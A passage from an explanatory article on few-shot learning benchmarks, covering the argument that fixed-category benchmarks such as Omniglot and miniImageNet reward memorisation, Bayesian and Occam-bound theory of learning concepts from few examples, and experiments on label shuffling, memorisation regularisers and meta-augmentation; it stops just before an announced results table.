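# Few-Shot Learning with an Unbounded Concept Vocabulary, and Whether Fixed-Category Benchmarks Reward Memorisation

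## Few-shot benchmarks and the argument against fixed categories

Few-shot learning means learning a new category, rule or function from a handful of examples. A child who has seen one picture of a giraffe can usually recognise the next giraffe, whereas an image classifier trained in the ordinary way needs hundreds or thousands of labelled pictures per category. Researchers who want to narrow that gap measure progress on benchmarks, which are collections of small learning problems with a common scoring rule. Most are fixed-category benchmarks, in which every problem comes from a finite list of named classes, such as kinds of animal or letters of known alphabets. Critics object that a learner can do well on these benchmarks with knowledge it stored in training, without forming any new concept. They would rather test learners on an unbounded concept vocabulary, in which concepts are made by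 combining parts, so nobody can list them all in advance.

### How an episode works

*Matching Networks for One Shot Learning* (Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues, 2016) set out the format that most later benchmarks share. Each small few-shot task is called an episode. A 5-way 1-shot episode has five classes and one labelled example of each. The classes might be dog, cat, frog, cupcake and phone, an example from *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?* (Raghu, Raghu and colleagues, 2019). The learner receives a support set of five photographs, one per class, labelled 1 to 5 in that order. It then has to label a query set of new photographs from the same classes. A new picture of a frog should be labelled 3, and guessing gets one query in five right. An N-way K-shot episode has N classes with K labelled examples of each, and the chance score is 1/N.

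*Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* (Snell, Swersky and Zemel, 2017) introduced the prototypical network, one of the simplest ways to build a classifier from five photographs. A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers, its embedding. The method averages the embeddings of each class's support images into a prototype and gives each query image the label of the nearest prototype. With one support image per class, the prototype is that image's embedding. The network's weights don't change during an episode, so success depends entirely on whether the network places images of the same class, such as frogs, near each other.

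That embedding comes from meta-training, which means training on many episodes so that the learner does well on new ones. For each episode, the training program picks classes at random from a training list, picks support and query images for them, computes the error on the queries and adjusts the weights to reduce it. Vinyals and colleagues justified the procedure with the principle that "test and train conditions must match", so a learner that will be tested with tiny support sets should be trained with them too. Snell and colleagues found that relaxing this principle improved results. For a 5-way 1-shot test on photographs, they trained on 30-way episodes, which require finer distinctions.

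The final score is the average accuracy on query images over several hundred test episodes, which use classes that never appeared in meta-training. Most popular benchmarks come with three lists that share no classes: one for training, one for choosing between versions of a model (validation), and one for testing (Setlur, Li and Smith, 2021, *Two Sides of Meta-Learning Evaluation*).

### Omniglot and miniImageNet

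Omniglot, one of two datasets used in much of the early research, contains 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. Its makers released it in 2015 as a challenge with five parts: recognising a character after one example, working out the strokes behind a drawing, drawing new examples of a character, inventing characters to fit a given alphabet, and inventing characters without a given alphabet. Machine-learning researchers took up mainly the recognition task. They also made it easier, as the dataset's makers pointed out in a progress report, *The Omniglot challenge* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2019).

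The original version allowed 964 characters from 30 alphabets for training, and each test trial offered 20 characters from a single alphabet. Vinyals and colleagues trained on 1,200 characters, counted each quarter-turn of a character as a separate class, for 4,800 classes in total, and mixed alphabets within an episode. A prototypical network has an error rate of 4.0 per cent on this later version. When Lake and colleagues retrained one for the original, its error rate was 13.7 per cent. Adding only the rotated characters reduced this to 6.0 per cent, so most of the improvement came with the additional classes and little with mixing alphabets. With only five alphabets to train on, the error rate rose to about 30 per cent, so the number of training characters clearly made a large difference to this method.

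Vinyals and colleagues built miniImageNet from the much larger ImageNet collection, partly because a dataset that fits in a computer's memory is convenient to use. It has 60,000 small colour photographs, 600 for each of 100 object classes. They trained on 80 classes and tested on the other 20. Ravi and Larochelle later introduced the split that became standard, which uses a different set of 100 classes, with 64 for training, 16 for validation and 20 for testing.

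Omniglot was always easier than miniImageNet. In 2017 the prototypical network scored 98.8 per cent on 5-way 1-shot tasks in Omniglot and 49.4 per cent on those in miniImageNet. By 2022 methods were nearly perfect on Omniglot, so *OmniPrint* (Sun, Tu and Guyon, 2022) offered a harder set of printed characters as a replacement. Omniglot and miniImageNet are now historical standards, but the argument over fixed categories developed around benchmarks of this kind.

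### Many tasks from few classes

The number of ways to choose five classes from miniImageNet's 64 training classes is

64 × 63 × 62 × 61 × 60 ÷ (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 7,624,512.

The labels 1 to 5 can be assigned to each set of five classes in 120 ways, which gives 914,941,440 different tasks, or roughly the 9.1 × 10⁸ that Setlur and colleagues report. Each class also has 600 photographs, so there are more than 10²⁰ possible one-shot support sets, and a learner will almost never see the same episode twice.

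A model trained on miniImageNet sees the same classes repeatedly. There are only 64 training classes and each episode uses five, so at least one class must repeat by the thirteenth episode, and after a thousand episodes the average class has appeared about 78 times. Telling five classes apart comes down to telling pairs of classes apart, and 64 classes make only 2,016 pairs. Researchers use the term task diversity for how many distinct tasks or concepts training contains and how widely they are spread. Because miniImageNet's millions of tasks are all built from 64 concepts, a paper that mentions only the number of tasks makes the training seem more diverse than it is.

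### The argument of 2020

*BONGARD-LOGO* (Nie, Yu and colleagues, 2020) contains the best-known statement of the case against fixed categories. Its benchmark is based on the Bongard problems, a hundred puzzles that the Soviet computer scientist Mikhail Bongard published in 1967. Each puzzle shows two sets of six pictures, and the solver has to find the rule that separates them. Nie and colleagues generated thousands of puzzles in this style with small drawing programs. They observed that the standard few-shot image benchmarks use a finite set of named categories. Many of the shapes in their own puzzles have no name and are hard to describe to someone who hasn't seen them, but a person can recognise them after a few examples. They wrote that such an infinite vocabulary "forbids a few-shot learner from memorizing geometrical arrangements" instead of developing an ability to conceptualise.

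Vedantam, Szlam and colleagues made a similar complaint in *CURI*, also published in 2020. They argued that standard benchmarks "consider only a fixed set of category labels", while people understand a phrase like "an apartment dog" the first time they hear it by combining concepts they already have.

Nie and colleagues offered their sentence as a property of their own design, not as a finding about learners trained on miniImageNet. An obvious reply is that the test classes of a fixed-category benchmark are already disjoint from the training classes, so a learner that has stored everything about 64 kinds of object has stored nothing about the 20 it will meet in the test. Setlur and colleagues go further. They argue that if training and test tasks came from one common pool of classes, it is very unlikely that more than a thousand training tasks would all fall on the same 64 classes and miss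 every test class. On their account, the usual benchmarks already test learners on a different distribution of tasks from the one they trained on.

### What a learner could memorise

The critics' argument requires that a learner can store something in training that still helps it on classes it has never seen. Three things could play this role, and they affect a test score quite differently.

One is the label of each training class. Suppose dogs carried the label 1 in every episode. A network could learn that dogs are 1 and never look at the support set. This is task memorisation: solving training tasks from stored knowledge while ignoring the support set. Yin, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Learning without Memorization*, define the complete form of it as

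I(ŷ*; D | x*, θ) = 0,

where ŷ* is the prediction, D the support set, x* the query and θ the trained weights. In words, once the query and the weights are fixed, the support set carries no information about the prediction. Their main illustration is a task in which the learner sees pictures of a rotated object and must report its angle relative to that object's standard position. With few training objects, a network can store the standard position of every one and reach a low training error. It then fails on a new object, whose standard position only the support set reveals. In some of their experiments, test performance fell to nearly random.

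Image benchmarks prevent this by shuffling the labels between episodes. In a second episode from Raghu and colleagues, the classes are airplane, frog, boat, car and pumpkin, and the label for frog has changed from 3 to 2. The training recipe in *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) likewise reassigns the labels at random after every update. A network that ignores the support set then cannot beat chance, even in training. Some tasks don't allow shuffling. Yin and colleagues give the example of a system that suggests medication from symptoms, where drugs cannot be reassigned to symptoms at random. But shuffling works for Omniglot and miniImageNet, and even without it, a learner that has stored labels will see its score collapse on held-out classes. Fixed categories therefore cannot reward this kind of memorisation, though they may reward another.

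A learner could also memorise the kind of distinction that defines a class. A class is always a character in Omniglot and a type of object in miniImageNet, and no episode requires sorting the same photographs by colour, number or background. *Are Few-Shot Learning Benchmarks too Simple?* (Huang, Larochelle and Lacoste-Julien, 2019) illustrates the problem with two puzzles. The first is a row of Mongolian characters, which a reader who knows no Mongolian can group without labels because sorting by character is familiar. The second is a row of symbols that differ in shape, colour and border style, and the reader needs labelled examples to know which difference counts. Testing on held-out classes does not guard against this kind of memorisation, because the same kind of distinction defines both the training and test classes. This seems to be the most serious version of the charge that benchmarks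 reward memorisation. Experimenters can test for it, as Huang and colleagues did, by hiding the support labels and measuring how much accuracy remains.

A network that has learned to detect features such as fur, wheels or the crossing of two strokes can use them to describe a new class. Raghu and colleagues studied this in MAML, a method that adjusts the network's weights by a few small steps on each support set. They asked whether those steps build a substantially new representation for the task, which they call rapid learning, or leave the representation learned in training nearly unchanged and only attach new labels to it, which is feature reuse. Feature reuse does raise scores on unseen classes. Whether it counts as memorisation is partly a matter of definition. The network has stored something, but it still learns the new class from its examples, even if it only places that class within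 an existing representation. People presumably also draw on earlier visual learning when they meet an unfamiliar alphabet. The memorisation complaint is stronger when a new concept needs a distinction that the stored features do not contain.

It is unclear which of these the 2020 sentence means. "Geometrical arrangements" suggests stored shapes, which would be a matter of features, while the contrast with conceptualising suggests the kind of distinction. The difference matters for benchmark design because an endless supply of new shapes prevents a learner from storing them all but does not by itself vary the kind of distinction. Every problem might still depend on which sequence of strokes made the shape. Nie and colleagues seem to have recognised this, since they mixed in other problems where the style of the strokes is irrelevant.

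### Three senses of "infinite"

The word "infinite" needs the same care, because writers on this subject use it for different things.

Sometimes "unbounded" means that concepts can grow longer without limit. Vedantam and colleagues define concepts with a grammar, a set of basic terms and rules for joining them. "There is a blue object" is a concept, and so is "there is a blue object and all the rest are squares". Any concept can be extended with another "and", "or" or "not", so the space of concepts is mathematically infinite. The benchmark contains 14,929 concepts sampled from that space.

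Elsewhere it means combinations too numerous to list. The nameless shapes of Nie and colleagues consist of two to nine strokes, each a line or an arc in one of five styles, with a length and an angle. They call this vocabulary infinite, but it is finite, because they limit the number of strokes and restrict lengths and angles to well-separated values so that positive and negative pictures are not too hard to tell apart. Even leaving length and angle aside, nine strokes with ten options each give a billion drawing programs, though some of these will produce the same shape. miniImageNet also has many combinations, with 7,624,512 possible sets of five classes, but each set only tests the same 64 classes again, whereas a combination of strokes makes a shape that the learner has to learn.

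The loosest sense, and probably the closest to what people do, is free description in natural language. The solution to one of Bongard's original puzzles is a rule in ordinary words, and the rule can mention anything. Vedantam and colleagues cite categories that people make up to serve a goal, such as things to take from one's apartment in a fire, which include children, dogs and keepsakes. These do not look alike, and the grammar of *CURI*, which describes properties such as colour, shape, size and position, cannot express what they have in common.

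In all three cases, the source of the concepts is unbounded. Any training set drawn from it is still finite, and a large enough network might memorise 14,929 rules. But an unbounded source can keep supplying test concepts that were not in the training set.

Several kinds of evidence bear on whether that supply changes what learners do. Theory addresses how a few examples could single out one concept among infinitely many. On the standard datasets, experimenters can hide the labels, freeze the features or alter the classes and see how far the scores fall. Other experimenters vary the number of concepts in training and look for a point at which a model stops relying on stored answers. Benchmarks with concepts from a grammar test learners on new combinations of known parts. Benchmarks with concepts in natural language mostly test vision-language models, which can answer questions about pictures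 in words. These models train on so many images and so much text that it is hard to be sure any concept is new to them. Experiments on adults and children are needed too, because the critics judge conceptualising by what people do with a few examples.

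## Theory: how a few examples can single out one of infinitely many concepts

In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, Tenenbaum used a guessing game to study how people learn from a handful of positive examples. A computer program accepts some of the whole numbers from 1 to 100 and rejects the rest. The player sees a few of the accepted numbers, such as 16, 8, 2 and 64, and has to work out which others the program would accept. Shown these four, adults settled on the powers of two.

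The four numbers don't force that answer, because they also fit "even numbers", "numbers under 80" and "powers of two except 32". There are 2¹⁰⁰ different sets of numbers between 1 and 100, and 2⁹⁶ of them, about 8 × 10²⁸, contain all four examples. Exactly half of those contain 32, and the same number contain 87. A player who treated every remaining set as equally likely would therefore have no more reason to accept 32 than 87, and further examples would not help. Philosophers call this problem underdetermination. Any finite set of examples fits many concepts that disagree about the next case, and infinitely many if the space of concepts is infinite.

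*A Theory of Universal Learning* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) shows that, under mild conditions, a learner can rule out no concepts and still have its error eventually fall to zero, whatever the true concept is. But there is no guarantee of how fast this happens. For any learning procedure and any rate of improvement, however slow, there is some concept and some source of examples on which the procedure does no better than that rate again and again. Eventual success is of little use to a learner with five examples, so it has to favour some concepts before it sees any examples. The probability it gives each concept beforehand is its prior.

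### A prior over an infinite space

Nobody can write down a probability for each of infinitely many concepts, but a grammar can generate them all from a few rules. Take four primitives: red, blue, circle and square. Suppose that a concept is a single primitive with probability 0.6, two smaller concepts joined by "and" with probability 0.2, and two smaller concepts joined by "or" with probability 0.2. The same rule generates each of the smaller concepts. If the four primitives are equally likely, then

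P(red) = 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15

P(red and square) = 0.2 × 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0045

P((red and square) or blue) = 0.2 × 0.0045 × 0.15 = 0.000135.

Each further primitive, with the "and" or "or" that attaches it, multiplies the probability by 0.03. The grammar produces infinitely many expressions, and their probabilities add up to 1. Some expressions mean the same thing, such as "red and square" and "square and red", so a concept's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the expressions for it. In the grammar behind *CURI*, Vedantam and colleagues found groups of up to 80 expressions that were true of exactly the same pictures in a set of 990,000.

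Any prior over an infinite space must favour short descriptions to some extent. At most a hundred concepts can have a probability of 1/100 or more, at most a thousand can have 1/1,000 or more, and so on. Only finitely many of the infinitely many expressions are short, so most long ones must be very improbable. The designer chooses how steeply probability falls with length. Vedantam and colleagues give a concept of *l* symbols a weight proportional to e^(−0.2*l*), so ten extra symbols make it about seven times less likely. They chose this form because people find longer logical rules harder to learn.

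Their formula works because they apply it only to the finite list of concepts they sampled for the benchmark. In the unlimited grammar, adding a clause such as "and its colour is red" takes about five symbols, which divides the weight by 2.7. But there are eight colours, and each can be added with "and" or "or", which gives sixteen possible clauses at every step. The number of expressions would grow faster than their weights shrink, so their total weight would be infinite. A prior over the whole grammar needs a steeper penalty, like the one in the toy example.

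The length of a description also depends on the language's primitives. "Powers of two" is short in a language that has a word for powers, and long in one that can only describe numbers by their digits. A learner with unsuitable primitives may be able to represent the right concept but give it a prior probability so low that a few examples cannot make up for it.

### Bayes' rule and the size principle

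Bayes' rule combines the prior with the examples. For a concept *h* and a set of examples *X*,

P(h | X) = P(X | h) P(h) ÷ Σ P(X | h′) P(h′),

where the sum runs over every concept h′ in the space. P(X | h) is the likelihood, the probability of seeing these particular examples if *h* is the true concept. To decide whether a new item belongs, an ideal learner doesn't have to choose a single concept. It adds up the probabilities P(h | X) of all the concepts that include the item.

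The likelihood depends on how the examples arise. Tenenbaum assumes that someone draws them at random from the concept itself. If *h* contains |h| items, each item has probability 1/|h| of being drawn, so *n* examples have likelihood

P(X | h) = (1/|h|)ⁿ

when they all belong to *h*, and 0 when any of them doesn't. Small concepts thus gain over large ones with every example that fits both. Tenenbaum calls this the size principle.

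The numbers from 1 to 100 include 50 even numbers and, excluding 1, six powers of two. The table shows how the beliefs of a player who considers only these two rules change, starting from equal priors.

| Examples seen | Odds for "powers of two" against "even numbers" | Probability that 10 belongs |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 8.3 to 1 | 0.11 |
| 16, 8 | 69 to 1 | 0.014 |
| 16, 8, 2 | 579 to 1 | 0.0017 |
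| 16, 8, 2, 64 | 4,823 to 1 | 0.0002 |

The last figure is (50/6)⁴, because if the program accepted all even numbers, four random draws would all be powers of two only once in 4,823 times. A player who initially thought "even numbers" a hundred times more likely than "powers of two" would still end up favouring powers of two by 48 to 1. A few examples can be enough in large part because each one provides about three bits of information, multiplying the odds by 8.3, while a yes-or-no label on an item picked without regard to the concept supplies at most one bit on average.

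Without a prior, the size principle would always favour the list of examples already seen, and the learner would accept nothing new. Given the examples 2, 8, 16 and 64, the likelihood of "powers of two except 32", which has only five members, is about twice that of "powers of two". The list of the four examples beats "powers of two" by (6/4)⁴, or about 5 to 1. A grammar counteracts this because a list or an exception takes more symbols to express than a rule. Tenenbaum's model instead leaves out arbitrary lists and rules with exceptions. Of its 5,083 candidate concepts, 5,050 are unbroken runs of numbers such as "16 to 23", and the other 33 are mathematical properties such as being even, prime or a multiple of ten. The model therefore illustrates the size principle only within a finite, hand-made list, and the harder problem of covering an infinite space is left to the grammar.

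Four examples also narrow the choice much less when the candidate concepts lie close together. After 16, 23, 19 and 20, the run from 16 to 23 has eight members and the run from 15 to 24 has ten, so the odds favour the shorter run by only (10/8)⁴, about 2.4 to 1. Many other runs fit nearly as well, so the ideal learner's confidence falls gradually on either side of the examples. In an earlier paper, Tenenbaum studied concepts that set a range on each of several measurements, such as rectangles when there are two measurements. These concepts overlap so densely that the learner needs around 50 examples to settle on the most specific rule. Whether a few examples are enough thus depends on the spacing of the concepts as well as their number. The shapes used by Nie and colleagues have well-separated lengths and angles, which makes those concepts easier to learn in this sense.

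The assumption about sampling matters. Suppose someone picks 16, 8, 2 and 64 for reasons unrelated to the concept, and the program answers yes to each. Then every concept that contains all four has the same likelihood, 1, and the odds between "powers of two" and "even numbers" remain the prior odds. Only a negative example, such as a no for 10, could rule out "even numbers". Vedantam and colleagues use this second kind of likelihood in *CURI*, where a support set contains 5 positive and 20 negative scenes and their ideal learners check only whether a concept gives the right labels. But they draw the positive scenes at random from those that satisfy the concept, so a learner that applied the size principle could learn more from the five positives than their ideal learners do.

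### A guarantee that holds for any prior

A Bayesian learner with a badly mistaken prior can be confidently wrong. Learning theorists have a more cautious result, often called the Occam bound, which doesn't require the prior to be accurate. Choose any prior P before seeing the examples. Then take *m* labelled examples, drawn independently from the same source that will supply the test items. With probability at least 1 − δ, every concept *h* that fits all *m* examples satisfies

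error(h) ≤ (ln 1/P(h) + ln 1/δ) ÷ m,

where the error is the fraction of new items that *h* labels wrongly and δ is the risk of an unlucky sample.

The proof starts with a single concept h with error ε. It labels one random example correctly with probability 1 − ε, and all *m* with probability (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). If ε exceeds the right-hand side of the bound, e^(−εm) is less than P(h) × δ. The prior probabilities add up to no more than 1, so summing over all concepts shows that the chance of any concept fitting the sample while breaking its own bound is at most δ.

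When all |C| concepts in a finite class are equally likely, the formula becomes the standard one in textbooks and class notes such as *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2009), which requires (1/ε) ln(|C|/δ) examples. The name goes back to *Occam's razor* (Blumer and colleagues, 1987), which showed that an efficient way of finding a nearly shortest hypothesis that fits the observations is also an efficient way of learning.

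The prior allows the Occam bound to cover an infinite space of concepts. A guarantee that treats all concepts alike depends on the class's VC dimension, the largest number of items that its concepts can label in every possible way. A grammar with "and", "or" and "not" can describe any division of a finite set of distinguishable scenes. If the supply of such scenes is unlimited, so is the VC dimension, and the uniform guarantee is vacuous. The Occam bound instead gives each concept its own guarantee, which is weaker for concepts that are less probable under the prior.

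This bound guarantees little when examples are few. Suppose a concept has a prior probability of 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million, which corresponds to a 20-bit description. With δ = 0.05, the numerator is 13.9 + 3.0, or about 16.9. A Bongard problem has twelve examples, which give a bound of 1.4. This is uninformative because no error rate can exceed 1. Lowering the bound to 10 per cent takes 169 examples. Even if the concept had a prior probability of 1, the confidence term alone would keep the bound at 25 per cent after twelve examples.

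Part of this gap reflects a real limit. Twelve yes-or-no labels can come out in only 2¹² = 4,096 ways, so they cannot distinguish a million concepts on their own. But part of it arises because the bound must cover the worst case, in which some wrong concepts differ from the true one on just a few items and are hard to rule out. Bousquet and colleagues point out that for a finite class and a fixed source of examples, the error falls exponentially as examples are added. If every wrong concept among the million mislabelled half of all items, the chance that any of them fit all *m* examples would be at most 2²⁰ × 2⁻ᵐ, so 25 examples would identify the concept exactly with a probability above 95 per cent.

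A learner may also have to accept a concept that fits most but not all of its examples. For this case, McAllester (2003), in *PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection*, shows that the true error exceeds the error on the sample by at most √((ln 1/P(h) + ln 1/δ) ÷ 2m). Keeping that excess below 10 percentage points for the 20-bit concept takes 843 examples. McAllester stresses that the bound holds whatever the relation between the prior and the process that produced the data, although a poor prior makes it weaker.

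The Bayesian account reaches stronger conclusions than the bound because it makes assumptions that the bound does not need. It assumes that the prior describes how likely each concept really is, so its error figures are averages over the concepts a learner will meet. In the number game, it also assumes that the examples come from inside the concept. The bound needs only a fixed source of labelled items that is the same in learning and testing. Both Bayesian assumptions may be reasonable in a few-shot benchmark, because the designer chooses how often each concept occurs and how to pick its examples. They need checking if a teacher picks especially helpful examples or if the test contains concepts that were not in training.

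Researchers disagree about what the bound implies for simplicity. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, relates the finite version to Hume's problem of induction, which asks what justifies conclusions about unseen cases. The theorem describes situations in which induction provably works with high probability, and Aaronson suggests that it comes surprisingly close to justifying Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simpler hypotheses, mathematically. Shalizi (2010), in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs*, accepts the theorem but doubts that simplicity has much to do with it, because the proof relies only on there being few short descriptions. Shalizi numbers all possible rules and keeps only those whose number is m^(m^m) for some prime *m* no larger than the number of examples. Most of these rules are enormously long programs, but there are so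 few of them that one that fits the data has the same sort of guarantee.

Shalizi seems to be right about the proof, since P can be any prior fixed in advance. This matters for the argument about benchmarks because the concepts stored in training also form a short list. A learner that considers only 64 stored concepts, all equally likely, reaches the 10 per cent guarantee after 72 examples instead of 169, if one of the 64 fits. By this measure, stored concepts help whenever they include the true one.

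### Two ideal learners and the compositionality gap

Vedantam and colleagues turned this into a way of measuring how much a test demands beyond the stored concepts. They compare two ideal Bayesian learners, which they call oracles. The weak oracle has a prior over the training concepts only and gives every other concept a probability of zero. The strong oracle has a prior over the whole space, which in practice means the combined list of training and test concepts. Both use Bayes' rule and average over all the concepts that fit. The compositionality gap is

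gap = M(strong oracle) − M(weak oracle),

where M is a score, such as accuracy, on episodes with test concepts. If the gap is near zero, a learner could do as well as possible with nothing but its training concepts. If the gap is large, those concepts cannot be enough, however cleverly the learner uses them.

Suppose the training concepts are "red" and "square" and the test concept is "red and square". The support set has a red square as a positive example and a red circle and a blue square as negatives. The red circle rules out "red", and the blue square rules out "square". The weak oracle has no consistent concept left, so applying Bayes' rule would mean dividing zero by zero. The strong oracle still has "red and square" and labels every new object correctly.

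A weak oracle might instead allow for an occasional wrong label. "Red" and "square" each fit two of the three examples, so they would end up equally likely. The oracle would accept a new red square and reject a blue circle, because the two concepts agree on both, but it could only guess about red circles and blue squares. On a query set with equal numbers of all four kinds of object, its accuracy would average 75 per cent, and the gap would be 25 points.

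If both negatives are blue circles instead, "red" and "square" both fit the support set. If the query set also contains only red squares and blue circles, the weak oracle scores 100 per cent and the gap disappears, though the test concept is as new as before. Keeping test concepts out of training is therefore not enough to make a test demanding. The negatives must also rule out the familiar concepts. Consistent with this, Vedantam and colleagues found smaller gaps with random negatives than with deliberately confusing ones.

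The measure has two limits. The strong oracle knows the list of test concepts in advance, which no real learner does. A learner that knew only the grammar would also have to spread its prior over infinitely many other concepts and would probably score somewhat lower, so the strong oracle's score is better treated as an upper bound than as a fair target. Calculating the gap also requires a computer to check every concept against every scene, which is easy for "red and square" but impossible for miniImageNet, because nobody has a list of all the categories a photograph might illustrate.

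A network that reuses learned features behaves like neither oracle. For example, a prototypical network might have learned one feature for redness and another for squareness, each equal to 1 or 0. A red square is then the point (1, 1), a red circle (1, 0), a blue square (0, 1) and a blue circle (0, 0). With the first support set, the positive prototype is (1, 1) and the two negatives average to (0.5, 0.5). Red squares are nearer to the positive prototype and everything else is nearer to the negative one, so the network makes no mistakes. It beats the weak oracle without inferring any rule that contains "and".

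The same features fail on "red or square, but not both". The positives (red circles and blue squares) and the negatives (red squares and blue circles) both average to (0.5, 0.5), so the two prototypes coincide and the network can do no better than chance. A network that scores above the weak oracle is therefore doing more than looking up whole concepts from training, but reused features may explain its higher score.

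### From ideal learners to trained networks

An oracle is a formula, and the theory does not determine which formula a network will come to resemble. If anything, the training objective favours the weak oracle. Suppose that "red" and "square" are equally common in training, that "red and square" never occurs there as a concept, and that a support set shows a red square as positive and a blue circle as negative. The best prediction is then that a red circle is positive with probability one half. A strong oracle that gave equal weight to all three concepts would predict one third, and so would do slightly worse in training. A network that minimised its training error perfectly would predict one half.

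Real networks don't reach this optimum, and a network with too little capacity to store every training concept might learn something more general. Experimenters have studied this possibility most precisely on small regression tasks, where they can calculate the predictions of both ideal learners.

The way networks learn is a further obstacle. A search through all short programs needs few examples but impossibly many steps, since there are 10²⁰ programs of 20 symbols from an alphabet of ten. Gradient training, which adjusts a network's weights in small steps, avoids the search but may need far more data. *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (Singhal, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) analyses parity rules, in which the label depends on whether an odd or even number of certain hidden positions in a string of bits contain a 1. If there are N such rules, the number of examples required by the Occam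 bound grows with ln N. For a simplified form of gradient training, the paper proves that the number must grow at least as fast as √N ÷ 2ᵇ, where *b* is the number of bits to which each gradient is rounded. At the usual 32 bits, this limit matters only when N is astronomically large, so the result is mainly a reason to doubt that a short description makes a concept easy for a network to learn.

The theory also doesn't explain where a good prior comes from. Tenenbaum based the candidate concepts for the number game on earlier analyses of which digits people judge to be similar, and left two settings of the prior adjustable. Vedantam and colleagues wrote their grammar by hand, taking into account what people find easy. Singhal and colleagues got their prior from a pretrained language model, which proposed short programs that might explain the examples. Their method ran each program and kept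 the one with the lowest error on held-out examples. With 200 labelled examples, it often recovered the exact rule, while networks trained from scratch commonly fitted the examples but failed on longer inputs.

In one run, the hidden rule was whether a number is prime. The language model first proposed simple rules about digits and eventually proposed the Miller–Rabin test, a textbook method for recognising primes, which matched every label. The examples picked out the right concept from an immense space of programs, as the theory allows, but the model had probably already learned that concept, since the test almost certainly appeared in its training text.

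## Altered benchmarks: what scores on fixed categories depend on

A network trained on a fixed list of categories might memorise labels, learn to make a particular kind of distinction or learn a set of features, and each would affect its scores differently. To tell these apart, researchers change one part of a standard benchmark and measure how far accuracy falls. Several groups did this between 2019 and 2023 by keeping the labels fixed, hiding them, freezing the features or redefining the classes. Most of their networks were small and learned only from the benchmark's own training data, so the results apply better to the methods of that period than to today's large models.

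### Fixed labels

The standard benchmarks shuffle labels between episodes. Yin and colleagues removed the shuffling to see what it prevents. In their version of Omniglot, each of 1,200 training characters kept one label from 1 to 20 throughout, so 60 characters shared each label. An episode still contained 20 characters, one per label. A network could now learn a single function from pictures to labels and solve every training task without error while ignoring the support set, which is complete task memorisation.

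Yin and colleagues call a collection of tasks mutually exclusive if no single function can solve them all. Shuffling the labels protects against memorisation by making tasks mutually exclusive, and fixing the labels removes that protection.

"Meta-Learning without Memorization" tested MAML, which adapts its weights to each support set. When each class kept the same label across tasks, MAML identified new characters 7.8 per cent of the time in 20-way 1-shot episodes, where guessing gives 5 per cent. On its training tasks, it scored 99.2 per cent before adapting to the support set, so adaptation could add at most 0.8 points. Results were similar on 5-way 1-shot miniImageNet, where MAML scored 99.4 per cent on the training tasks before adaptation but only 26.3 per cent on new classes. Copying the label of the most similar support image gave 41.1 per cent on the new classes.

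Yin and colleagues also ran the pose task, in which a network reports an object's angle relative to its standard position. They used 50 objects for training and 15 for testing, and rescaled the angles to run from 0 to 10. MAML's mean squared error on the new objects was 5.39. The error was 8.48 for a conditional neural process, which condenses the support set into a short list of numbers and passes it to a second network along with the query. If all angles are equally likely, always answering 5 gives an error of about 8.3, so the conditional neural process did no better on new objects than a constant guess.

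### Two ways to prevent task memorisation

The remedy that Yin and colleagues propose is a regulariser, an extra term in the training objective, which makes it costly to store information in the weights. They first divide the weights into two groups. The weights that adapt to the support set, or process it, remain unrestricted. Each of the others becomes a bell curve with a learned mean μ and a learned spread σ, and training draws a fresh value from the curve at every step. Training then minimises

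prediction error + β × D_KL(q(θ) ‖ r(θ)),

where q(θ) stands for the learned curves and r(θ) for standard curves with mean 0 and spread 1. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much information it takes to specify the learned curves starting from the standard ones.

For a single weight, the divergence is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). A weight with μ = 0 and σ = 1 has zero divergence, but it is pure noise and stores nothing. Holding a weight near 1 with a spread of 0.1 gives a divergence of 2.3 nats, or about 3.3 bits. A network that memorises the labels of 1,200 characters needs many precise weights, and each adds to the penalty, whereas a network that reads the labels from the support set can use the unrestricted weights, which add nothing. The coefficient β scales the penalty. If it is too low, the network memorises, and if it is too high, the network cannot store even what it needs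 to process images. Yin and colleagues connect the penalty to a bound of the same family as McAllester's, in which the divergence replaces the term ln 1/P(h).

In a small experiment on sine waves, the network received a few points from a curve and a code identifying which of 20 training amplitudes the curve had. Without the penalty, the network memorised the amplitude for each code. With the penalty, the weights connected to the code shrank almost to zero, and the network inferred the amplitude from the points.

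On the larger tasks, the regulariser raised MAML's accuracy with fixed labels from 7.8 to 83.3 per cent on Omniglot and from 26.3 to 43.6 per cent on miniImageNet. It cut MAML's pose error from 5.39 to 2.26. Weight decay, which pushes all weights towards zero, was much less effective. It reduced the conditional neural process's pose error from 8.48 to 6.86, while the regulariser reduced it to 2.89. This is probably because weight decay also restricts the part of the network that processes the support set.

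Rajendran, Irpan and Jang (2020), in *Meta-Learning Requires Meta-Augmentation*, changed the data instead of the network. Ordinary data augmentation alters a picture, for example by cropping it, and keeps the label. Meta-augmentation keeps the picture and alters the label, using the same random key for the support and query sets of an episode. The network has to recover the key from the support set before it can answer a query. If *X* is the picture, *Y* the original label, *Y′* the altered one and ε the key, then

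H(Y′ | X) = H(Y | X) + H(ε),

where H measures uncertainty in bits. The formula holds as long as the picture and the altered label together determine the key.

Label shuffling is meta-augmentation with a permutation as the key. Five labels have 120 permutations, so one altered label does not determine the key and the formula doesn't apply exactly. But shuffling still raises the uncertainty about a picture's label from zero to log₂ 5 (about 2.3 bits), the maximum for five labels. For the pose task, Rajendran and colleagues added the same random offset to all the angles in an episode. With four possible offsets (two bits), MAML's error fell from 3.74 to 2.34, close to what the regulariser had achieved.

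The starting error of 3.74 is lower than the original 5.39 because Rajendran and colleagues had switched off weight decay, which they found was limiting MAML's performance. So memorisation was not the only cause of the large error that Yin and colleagues reported.

### What shuffling adds besides new labels

In the standard procedure, each new episode also has a new combination of classes. Rajendran and colleagues separated the effect of mixing classes from that of shuffling labels on 5-way 1-shot tasks. In one version, they divided the training classes into fixed groups of five and kept each class's label fixed. In another, they kept the groups but shuffled the labels within them. The third version was the standard procedure, which mixes classes freely. The table gives percentage accuracy on new classes.

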